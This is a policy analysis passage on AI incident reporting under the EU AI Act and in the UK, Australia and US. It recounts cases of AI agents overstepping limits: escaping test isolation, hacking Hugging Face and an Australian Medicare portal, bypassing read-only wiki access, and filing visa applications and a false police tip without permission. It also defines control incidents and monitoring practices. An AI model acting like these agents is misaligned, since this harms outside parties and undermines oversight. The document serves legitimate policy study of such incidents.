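OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, so no court or regulator has had to decide whether the law required it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI had a legal duty to report only if the AI Act applied to models it was testing and the attack led to a harm listed in Article 3(49). If the harm does not quite fit the list, a duty could exist only if the Code of Practice or the Commission's guidance can extend the list.

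The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes such work from the act's scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, adds that the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" both depend on a release in the EU. It argues that, together, these definitions make it doubtful that duties such as incident reporting apply to an unreleased model.

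The exclusion would not apply to a model that OpenAI had already released, even if the company was also testing it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models go further and treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as a single model, before and after release. Under the guidelines, a new version still being tested could fall under the act because the provider had already released an older one.

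The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, namely processes that are essential for providing a service to others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites Recital 97, which makes an exception for purely internal use, but not for models with systemic risk. But a recital explains a law and cannot override its articles, and a hacking test is hard to describe as a process essential for serving customers.

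Another reply is that the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and OpenAI's agents did reach the real world. But the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside it. If every model involved was unreleased and came from a new training run, the exclusion is probably the best argument that OpenAI owed no report.

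**A listed harm.** Article 3(49) does not mention cyberattacks. Nobody died in the Hugging Face intrusion. The company contained it, so it is hard to argue that it irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, even if a platform for sharing models qualifies. Serious harm to property fits better, since the agents got into internal datasets and took credentials. But Hugging Face could replace the credentials, and the draft guidance for high-risk systems gives weight to whether harm is permanent. Under the fundamental-rights clause, the duty to report would depend on which files the agents opened. The clause would fit if they had obtained personal data, because EU data-protection law protects a fundamental right.

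An incident counts if it leads to harm "directly or indirectly", so the later consequences of stolen data could also qualify. A company would have trouble judging those consequences within days.

The Code of Practice treats serious cybersecurity breaches as clearly serious incidents and sets a five-day limit for reporting them. According to Hennis, OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, which committed it to reporting an attack like this one. But the EU's legislators wrote the list in Article 3(49), and neither the Commission nor a group of experts can add to it through a voluntary code. The Court of Justice would make the final decision on what the list means.

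A signatory still has good reason to follow the Code, because the act lets developers use it to show that they comply with Article 55. A company that has not signed could argue that only the act's text binds it, and a break-in by its AI agents could then go unreported. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The EU could fix this by amending Article 3(49) to include serious cyberattacks and by stating that the exclusion for testing ends once a model acts on outsiders' systems.

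### What OpenAI reported and what it left out

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but did not formally report an earlier incident involving RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Its agents had used the registry in May 2026, two months before the attack. Independent security researchers, not OpenAI, disclosed this on 11 September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

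Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on the disputed facts. Harmless downloads would not meet the definition of a serious incident. A failed attempt to exploit a flaw would probably be a near miss, which the Code would have required OpenAI to consider but not report. Only a successful attack would raise the same questions as the Hugging Face case. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty to report fairly narrowly, since it reported only the worst of its known incidents.

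Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident from May. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes how thousands of OpenAI agents took over a wiki run by German software developers. The agents had read-only access but got around the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages. Asked about the wiki on 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Hennis took this to mean a report about the wiki, but Euractiv states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident and not the wiki. As the Brussels Times gives his answer, Regnier did not say which incident the report covered, so he may well have meant the Hugging Face report.

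In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of its models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. This came about four months late for the RubyGems and wiki cases.

### Information requests and a possible investigation

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used this power later that month, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to these requests.

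By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had each received requests about their summer incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. In November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

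The Commission had to ask how many incidents there had been, even though Article 55 had been in force for over a year. A working reporting system would have given it at least a rough count.

The Brussels Times reported in September that the Commission was "investigating" the German wiki, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) used the same word for both companies in October. The word was fair in its ordinary sense, since officials were trying to find out what had happened, but premature in its legal sense. In early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*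 (Stanciuc, 2026).

The same people suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory avoids the question of whether a cyberattack is a listed harm, but it conflicts with the act's exclusion for research, and lawyers were already disputing the act's reach in October. The timing is also a problem, because the Commission's power to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's annual turnover began on 2 August, after the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents in May. The Commission would have a stronger case against a failure to report that continued past that date.

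### Outside investigation and shared lessons

The EU does not require anyone independent to investigate a serious incident. Under Article 73, the provider examines its own system, in cooperation with the authorities. Under Article 55, the developer tells the AI Office what happened and how it might respond. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and appoint outside experts, but a report does not oblige it to do either. METR could read OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI had invited it. In November, an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. The letter, which Uuk summarises, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

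There is also no routine way for lessons from incident reports to reach other developers. The AI Office does not have to warn them after it receives a report, and the act does not require an annual public summary like California's. On 16 November the AI Office did give an advisory forum of outside organisations a review of technological developments that included incidents, but the Commission decides how much detail to give. The Commission also wants its reporting for high-risk systems to fit with the OECD's work on a common format. Other developers first learned what had happened at RubyGems from outside researchers, four months after OpenAI's agents had been there.

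## Proposals for a reporting regime in the United Kingdom and Australia

The EU's rules do not cover the United Kingdom or Australia, and each has had its own proposals for reporting AI incidents. The British proposal came from a think tank in 2024. Australia's proposals came mostly from its government and parliament, after an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026.

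### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, made its proposal in Tommy Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* (2024), which described the lack of an effective reporting system as "a concerning gap" in the UK's plans for regulating AI. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014, but that count doesn't show how many the government had missed.

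The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) leads on AI policy in the UK. Shaffer Shane wrote that it had no central, up-to-date picture of incidents as they emerged. Some regulators would collect some reports, but he thought these were unlikely to capture new kinds of harm from the most advanced models. He listed four kinds of incident that DSIT could miss:

- failures of highly capable general-purpose models, including discrimination and misaligned agents, which pursue aims that nobody gave them;
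- failures in the government's own use of AI, such as a system that wrongly cuts off somebody's benefits;
- misuse, such as disinformation campaigns or work on a biological weapon;
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, as when a chatbot encouraged a Belgian man to end his life in 2023.

CLTR wanted a reporting system to serve three purposes. It would monitor how AI causes harm in practice, so that the government could correct its regulation. It would coordinate the response to major incidents and then investigate their causes. And it would pick up early warnings of larger harms for two government teams that assess AI risks, the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the Central AI Risk Function. Officials can monitor trends with figures that arrive every few months, but they need staff on call at night to coordinate a response.

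CLTR recommended that the government first report incidents in its own use of AI. DSIT could add a section on incidents to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the existing template for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use. Next, DSIT would ask regulators and outside experts where the worst gaps were. It would also build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database for the most urgent gap. The database could eventually include every regulator's AI reports.

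Starting with the government's own systems is sensible because ministers can tell their departments to report without passing a law. It would also test the forms and the triage on real cases. But it would do little about misaligned agents or biological weapons, which are the better reasons for having a national system. By proposing the second step, CLTR acknowledged that nobody had yet mapped the gaps in detail, so its claim that regulators would miss the new harms was a reasonable prediction that DSIT still had to check.

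CLTR returned to the subject in September 2025 with a report on how prepared the UK was for AI security incidents. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarised its warning that the risk of major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure, was growing as AI became more powerful and widely used.

A month after CLTR's first report, a new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In March 2025, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his own bill. It would have set up an AI authority to look for gaps between regulators, similar to CLTR's second step, but it would not have required anyone to report incidents.

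### How an incident can fall between British regulators

The UK has relied on existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. The medicines regulator handles AI in medical devices, for example, and the financial regulators handle it in banks. Reports therefore go to people who understand the setting. A medical device specialist can judge better than an AI generalist whether a wrong scanner reading endangered a patient.

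The difficulty is that a regulator's reporting rules depend on the kind of company or the kind of harm, and an AI failure may involve neither. Suppose that a British furniture retailer uses an AI agent to order stock. One night the agent finds a way into a wholesaler's private system, reads its price files to get a better deal, and deletes the log entries that show what it did. Nobody had told it to do any of this. The main reporting duties would apply as follows:

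| Recipient | What organisations must report | Does the case qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection regulator | Breaches of personal data that put people at risk | No, the files held only prices |
| Financial regulators | Serious problems at the firms they supervise | No, neither company is a financial firm |
| Medicines regulator | Serious incidents involving medical devices | No |
| Health and Safety Executive | Deaths, certain injuries and dangerous occurrences at work | No |
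| Regulators of essential services, such as energy and water | Cyber incidents that significantly disrupt those services | No |

If the wholesaler noticed the intrusion, it could go to the police or the National Cyber Security Centre. Both would mainly want to know how the intruder got in and how to keep it out. They would be less interested in what in the model led the agent to cover its tracks, which matters to every other business that uses the model. The retailer might complain to the model's developer, but regulators would still not know about the fault.

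If the files had contained customers' addresses, the data-protection regulator would probably have received a report, though it would have been more about the addresses than the agent. If a bank had used the same agent, a financial regulator might have heard about the incident. Two regulators could then each hold a report of the same fault under different headings and have no reason to compare them.

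CLTR's database would help with those two reports by bringing them together, but not with the furniture retailer if it only collected what regulators already receive. To cover the retailer's case, DSIT or another body would have to accept reports directly from companies and the public, and publicise the address well enough for a wholesaler's IT manager to find it.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

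Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had an address for outsiders to write to, and OpenAI used it. In November 2026 a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs what happened from those messages.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then hacked into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

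OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the team emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The team described a security vulnerability that an OpenAI model had identified. They said that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, and that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

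Cybersecurity staff found the email about 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They started to validate the vulnerability on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The government therefore received its first notice 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it. A legal deadline would have shortened only the second period. Under a 72-hour rule like New York's, with the clock starting on 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it came but still eight weeks after the breach. Australia could have learned of the breach in June only if OpenAI had been watching its agents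 as they worked, or at least checking their logs every few days. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does not make the company look for incidents, and may even discourage it from looking.

According to the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in its timing and method, although the company had been constructive since. The review also criticised the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious cyber activity but were not designed to recognise this new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they were slow to consider its wider implications.

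This is an easy mistake to make with an email about a vulnerability. Security teams regularly receive such tips and normally respond by checking the flaw and fixing it, as Services Australia did. This case was unusual because a company's own software had broken in while doing a research task. A question on the reporting form about whether an AI system had acted without instructions would have made that fact prominent, and a clearinghouse could have sent the answer to the AI Safety Institute on the first day.

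OpenAI apologised on 29 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry in October and accepted that the company should have alerted the government sooner. He outlined changes including immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. He also said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting framework in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

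### What Australia has proposed

The bipartisan committee that ran the inquiry wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October with its early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies, where they would report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

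Resident experts could address the weakness that deadlines do not. An expert with access to OpenAI's logs might have found the breach before the company's own review did, and would not have needed a lawyer's approval to report it. But a handful of experts cannot read the logs of billions of agent runs, so they would depend on the company's monitoring tools, and therefore partly on its view of what counts as suspicious.

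On 10 November the government published the PM&C review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the ones on reporting. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Recommendation 4 is that it explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protections for developers and others who make disclosures. These would be modelled on Australia's existing "Limited Use" protections, which restrict what the government may do with information that a company shares about a cyber incident.

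If parliament adopts that wording, Australia's duty will be much broader than California's. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and Albanese called its direct implications minor, so it would fall far below California's thresholds for harm, but it would still be a cyber incident caused by an agent. The failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare was a near miss, and the institute could have learned from a prompt report that an AI agent had been testing its defences.

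Ministers went further than the review by announcing a new AI safety regulator, which could impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could also penalise companies that refuse to let the AI Safety Institute independently check their models. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

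None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The word "rapidly" could mean a day or a fortnight. Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether the June breach would have violated the planned laws.

The review also asked officials to consider changes to the criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models' harmful conduct. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, but a company responsible for a later incident might. The offence could work against Recommendation 4, because a good incident report contains much of what a prosecutor would want to know. Parliament could bar prosecutors from using a company's own report as evidence but let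 them build a case from other sources. Even then, companies would probably report less candidly than if the offence did not exist.

Australia also has limited influence over companies that train most of their models elsewhere, as the review acknowledges. It recommends encouraging frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, partly to give the government more leverage over them, and suggests exchanging staff with them. A company that trains nothing in Australia could ignore the committee's proposed condition on training. A fine is easier to enforce against a company with offices and customers in the country, as long as the government is willing to risk the company leaving.

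## Proposals for a United States federal incident hub

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so the US government is better placed than Australia or the EU to learn what their agents do. But no federal office collects reports of AI incidents in general. Policy groups published four designs for a federal reporting system in 2024, and members of Congress have proposed several bills. Since October 2026, the White House has been trying to set up its own reporting process.

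### Four designs from 2024

*Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities*, by Castro at the Center for Data Innovation, asked Congress to have the US AI Safety Institute, then a new part of NIST, run two national databases. One would cover incidents and the other vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a model that could cause harm later. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, by Dixon and Frase (2024) at CSET, proposed a common framework for mandatory filings, voluntary submissions and reports from the public.

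The other two designs are versions of a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Message Incoming*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Robusto also argued for it in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a shorter memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

| Design | What is mandatory | Who may file | What the public sees | Who analyses the reports |
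|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro | Left open, but only incidents with tangible harm would need a report | Mostly existing agencies, plus researchers who find flaws | Information for consumers and businesses on how AI performs | AI Safety Institute |
| Dixon and Frase | Prompt reports of "covered" incidents, which later work would define | Companies under a duty, volunteers from industry, and anyone else | Left largely open | The receiving body, with an independent board for significant incidents |
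| Croxton and colleagues | Nothing | Companies, researchers, whistleblowers, civil society and the public | A less detailed version of the data | NIST |
| Robusto | Nothing | Developers, researchers, whistleblowers and people harmed by AI | Left open | NIST |

The proposals differ mainly on whether companies should be required to report. Croxton and colleagues want reporting to burden the sender as little as possible. The form would require very little detail but accept any amount, and senders could reveal their names only to the hub's staff. Contributors might also be rewarded with earlier or fuller access to the hub's data. A company could withhold even a redacted version of its report from other contributors, but it would then lose that access.

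The reward would be worth little at first, because a new hub has no reports in it. Robusto's memo leaves out the reward and puts more weight on legislation, which could guarantee that the hub keeps reports confidential and secure. Croxton and colleagues also expect companies to report because it builds public trust and earns them favour with enforcement agencies. Events in 2026 partly support this, since companies disclosed incidents that no law clearly required them to. But they were often slow, as OpenAI was in telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

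Dixon and Frase propose requiring companies to report some incidents and using voluntary reports to catch others. They cite evidence that places with mandatory reporting have higher reporting rates and significantly fewer adverse events. This is only an association, and places that already take safety seriously may be quicker to adopt a mandate. More importantly, Dixon and Frase leave the definition of a covered incident to later work. California has a mandatory system, but officials there concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below its reporting threshold.

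### What the designs would record

The 2024 designs also differ on how serious an event has to be to qualify. Castro wanted reports only of incidents that cause tangible harm, and only in some sectors. Both versions of the hub use the OECD's definitions and accept hazards as well as incidents, so a company could report that a model had shown a dangerous ability before anybody had used it. Robusto's examples range from AI agents that crash a financial market to a tenant-screening company that agreed to pay over $2 million after accusations of racial discrimination. The hub could record the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed, but Castro's incident database would probably leave them out.

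Castro's second database would partly make up for this. He modelled it on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which has given known software flaws standard names since 1999 so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning concerns. Hundreds of organisations in 40 countries take part. Researchers who found a phrase that got past the safeguards of three AI models could register it, and a company building a product on one of those models could look it up. Misbehaviour by agents is harder to register this way. For example, a tendency to look for the real website when a test page breaks does not come from a faulty line of code, and it may appear in one run out of thousands.

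Castro would leave many reports with the agencies that already receive them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, would keep its existing recall database but note when AI had made a product unsafe. The AI Safety Institute would then combine such records from several agencies into a "supra-database". This would cost little and keep reports with specialists, but those specialists would have to recognise when AI was the cause. The institute would also need to collect reports of cases that no agency covers.

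In Dixon and Frase's "federated" framework, a central authority sets minimum requirements and other agencies or outside groups adapt them. Their survey of existing databases covered the AI Incident Database, which held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents in September 2023, and the AIAAIC repository, which had more than 1,100 entries that July. Dixon and Frase wanted a common standard because the two databases classified harm differently, which made their data hard to compare.

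### Analysts, investigators and cost

In the voluntary hub, NIST staff would follow up on credible threats and share them with other departments, including Defense and Homeland Security. They could also pass relevant incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, although Croxton and colleagues want steps to limit retribution against organisations that reported incidents voluntarily.

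Dixon and Frase propose sending significant incidents to an independent board. They also suggest giving AI systems an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which might save a snapshot of the model's technical data and surroundings during an incident. They accept that companies would worry about trade secrets and security. A recorder would suit agents well, because investigators can learn a great deal from a saved record of what an agent reasoned and did, as METR did at OpenAI. It would also help with incidents that nobody notices at the time, such as the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found only by going back through old agent runs.

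Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. They took the lower figure from the AI Safety Institute's initial funding and based the upper one on a mandatory federal programme for reporting cyber incidents, which had $73.9 million in 2024. They presumably discounted that amount because the hub would be voluntary. Neither figure is based on the expected number of reports or the number of analysts needed to read them.

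### Bills in Congress

In May 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure AI Act, which would have established a public database of AI safety and security incidents. In September 2024, the House science committee approved a more modest bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which, as Robusto describes it, would have required a report on establishing an incident database. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

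The bills of late 2026 are far more ambitious. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three:

- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House;
- the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff;
- the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. It would be an obvious place to send incident reports, but the bills rely mainly on testing models. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in long runs or on the open internet. The visa applications and the Hugging Face attack both came from models under test, so the regulator would also need reports of accidents that happen during testing.

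The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as Australia's parliamentary committee proposed. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability would give companies a strong reason to prevent such actions, but also a reason to keep quiet about any that nobody else had noticed.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a company might have to report to a federal regulator as well as to California, New York and Illinois. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028.

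### The visa applications and the false police tip

The White House acted sooner, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government websites without permission. On 8 October 2026, the company told the State Department that a model had submitted visa applications. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the model submitted one in May and 19 in August through a public form. The department learned of the first application about five months after it was submitted, and of the others at least five weeks after. It said its systems were not compromised.

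Anthropic published its own account the next day, describing several incidents without naming the systems affected. One involved a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders, according to Fortune and The Business Times. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the site a false tip, which was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

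Both cases did little damage, but either could have done more. An officer might have spent days on the false tip, and visa staff might have opened a file on someone who did not exist. The State Department and the Philadelphia police also had no reason to discuss the cases with each other. If each had sent a report to a clearinghouse over the summer, an analyst might have seen that two public bodies were receiving false submissions through online forms, although neither body could have named the sender.

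### The White House's demand for reports

On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had recently set up, responded to Anthropic's disclosure by telling AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm. According to an Axios report cited by Aydogan, the task force considered this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but it named no penalty or means of enforcement. The following week its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

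The demand is probably not legally binding, because the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*) and an official body cannot create a legal duty just by announcing one. Ignoring the demand could still be risky. Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Companies that sell abroad would take that seriously, but engineers could not learn from such a threat which events to report, to whom, or by when.

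A separate White House accord has a similar weakness. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed the accord, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Trump has called it "morally binding".

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and put Michael in charge of designing a reporting process to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) and other problems. It also adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited.

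*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November the task force discussed how to get critical sectors to report attacks by AI, a month before the US law behind cyber information-sharing was due to expire. The task force also wanted clearer reporting requirements with less duplication, and it urged agencies to give companies that report in good faith at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). Reports from victims would be useful too, since Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. But a hospital or a power company usually cannot tell whether an attacking agent was following a criminal's instructions or acting on its own.

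### How federal guidance defines a control incident

On 16 October, three federal agencies published guidance that describes what to look for. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. The NSA is the government's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA is its civilian cybersecurity agency. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

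The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be implicit, but the operator must use them to set the limits of the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

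The definition would probably apply to known and hypothetical cases as follows:

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents use an improvised message board | Yes | They got round the controls meant to isolate them |
| Claude files visa applications on the real website | Probably | It left the practice form, though a company could dispute whether this was "significant" |
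| An OpenAI agent tries and fails to get non-public Australian health data | A near miss at least | The attempt failed, but the agent may already have gone beyond its task |
| A criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them | No | An attacker instructed the agent |
| A recruitment tool unlawfully rejects women | No | It breaks none of the operator's controls |

This definition covers much more agent misbehavior than California's. It doesn't require death, injury, financial loss or any effect outside the company. It expressly includes events during development and evaluation, so OpenAI could not argue that a hacking test falls outside it. The message board would have counted as soon as agents began using it, well before they attacked Hugging Face.

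NIST, NSA and CISA separate a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face attack was both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves a machine in a way nobody allowed, could cause a control incident without any hacking. For other kinds of harm, the definition of a control incident is much narrower than the OECD definitions that the voluntary hub would use, so a hub built only around control incidents would miss discrimination, fraud and most criminal misuse.

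Staff may have trouble applying the definition in the first hours of an incident because they have to know whether an attacker instructed the agent. Hugging Face at first suspected that one had. Companies also have wide discretion over what counts as "significant". The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until companies share a scale, one may record an event as a control incident while another dismisses it, and their totals will not be comparable.

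### What the guidance asks companies to do

The practices follow five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Several would have helped in the 2026 cases. Companies should limit communication between agents to intended channels and, where possible, let agents reach only an approved list of network addresses. A strict list might have stopped Claude from reaching the State Department's form. Companies should also expect agents to find and exploit security flaws frequently, and should be able to shut the agents down quickly.

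The reporting stage has three practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Companies should rehearse detection, reporting and recovery in drills. They should also open channels for outsiders to report control incidents. The owner of a hacked website could then write directly to the developer's safety staff instead of to customer support, but would first have to know which developer's agent had hacked the site. A clearinghouse could take the report without knowing that and pass it to several developers, who could search their logs for the website's address.

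The detection practices may matter more than the reporting practices, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends that companies monitor for unexpected activity and check that their monitors work. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the closed environments in which companies test models.

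### What operates today

No federal law specifically requires developers to report control incidents, and many of these incidents would not trigger California's law or the securities and data-breach rules.

Some information does reach the federal government or pass through it. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The shared information would be closer to Castro's second database than to a record of what agents have done. Hashim and colleagues report that the task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If a company gives its auditors its logs, they could find incidents it had overlooked.

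Michael's process was still in preparation in mid-November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists sharing incident information as future work, along with deciding which responsibilities fall to a model's developer, the business that deploys it and the people who use it. In October, Anthropic had to contact the State Department and the task force separately.

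## Confidential reports and protection from legal liability

An AI company that tells the government frankly how its agent escaped from a test also creates evidence against itself. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need those facts to prevent the next failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to prove what the company knew and when. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep the report short or to argue that the event did not have to be reported.

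### Confidential, anonymous and privileged reports

The body that receives a confidential report promises not to name the sender, and its staff can call the sender with questions. But an agency's promise does not normally bind a court, which can order the agency to hand over the report unless a statute forbids it.

If a report is anonymous, the clearinghouse has no name to disclose. But analysts cannot ask follow-up questions or check that the sender works at the company. The sender also cannot prove later that he or she made the report, which makes it hard to offer leniency for reporting.

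A privileged report is one that the law keeps out of court. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives this protection to analyses of errors that hospitals send to specialist safety organisations. A patient who sues generally cannot obtain the analysis but can obtain the medical records, because the privilege does not cover records that the hospital keeps for other purposes. An AI law could likewise protect a developer's analysis of an incident while allowing courts to obtain the AI agent's logs.

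An engineer who reports an incident against her employer's wishes mostly needs the receiving body to keep her name secret. A company gains little from anonymity if the victim already knows whose AI agent caused the harm, so it will care more about legal privilege, which can keep its report from being used as evidence against it.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

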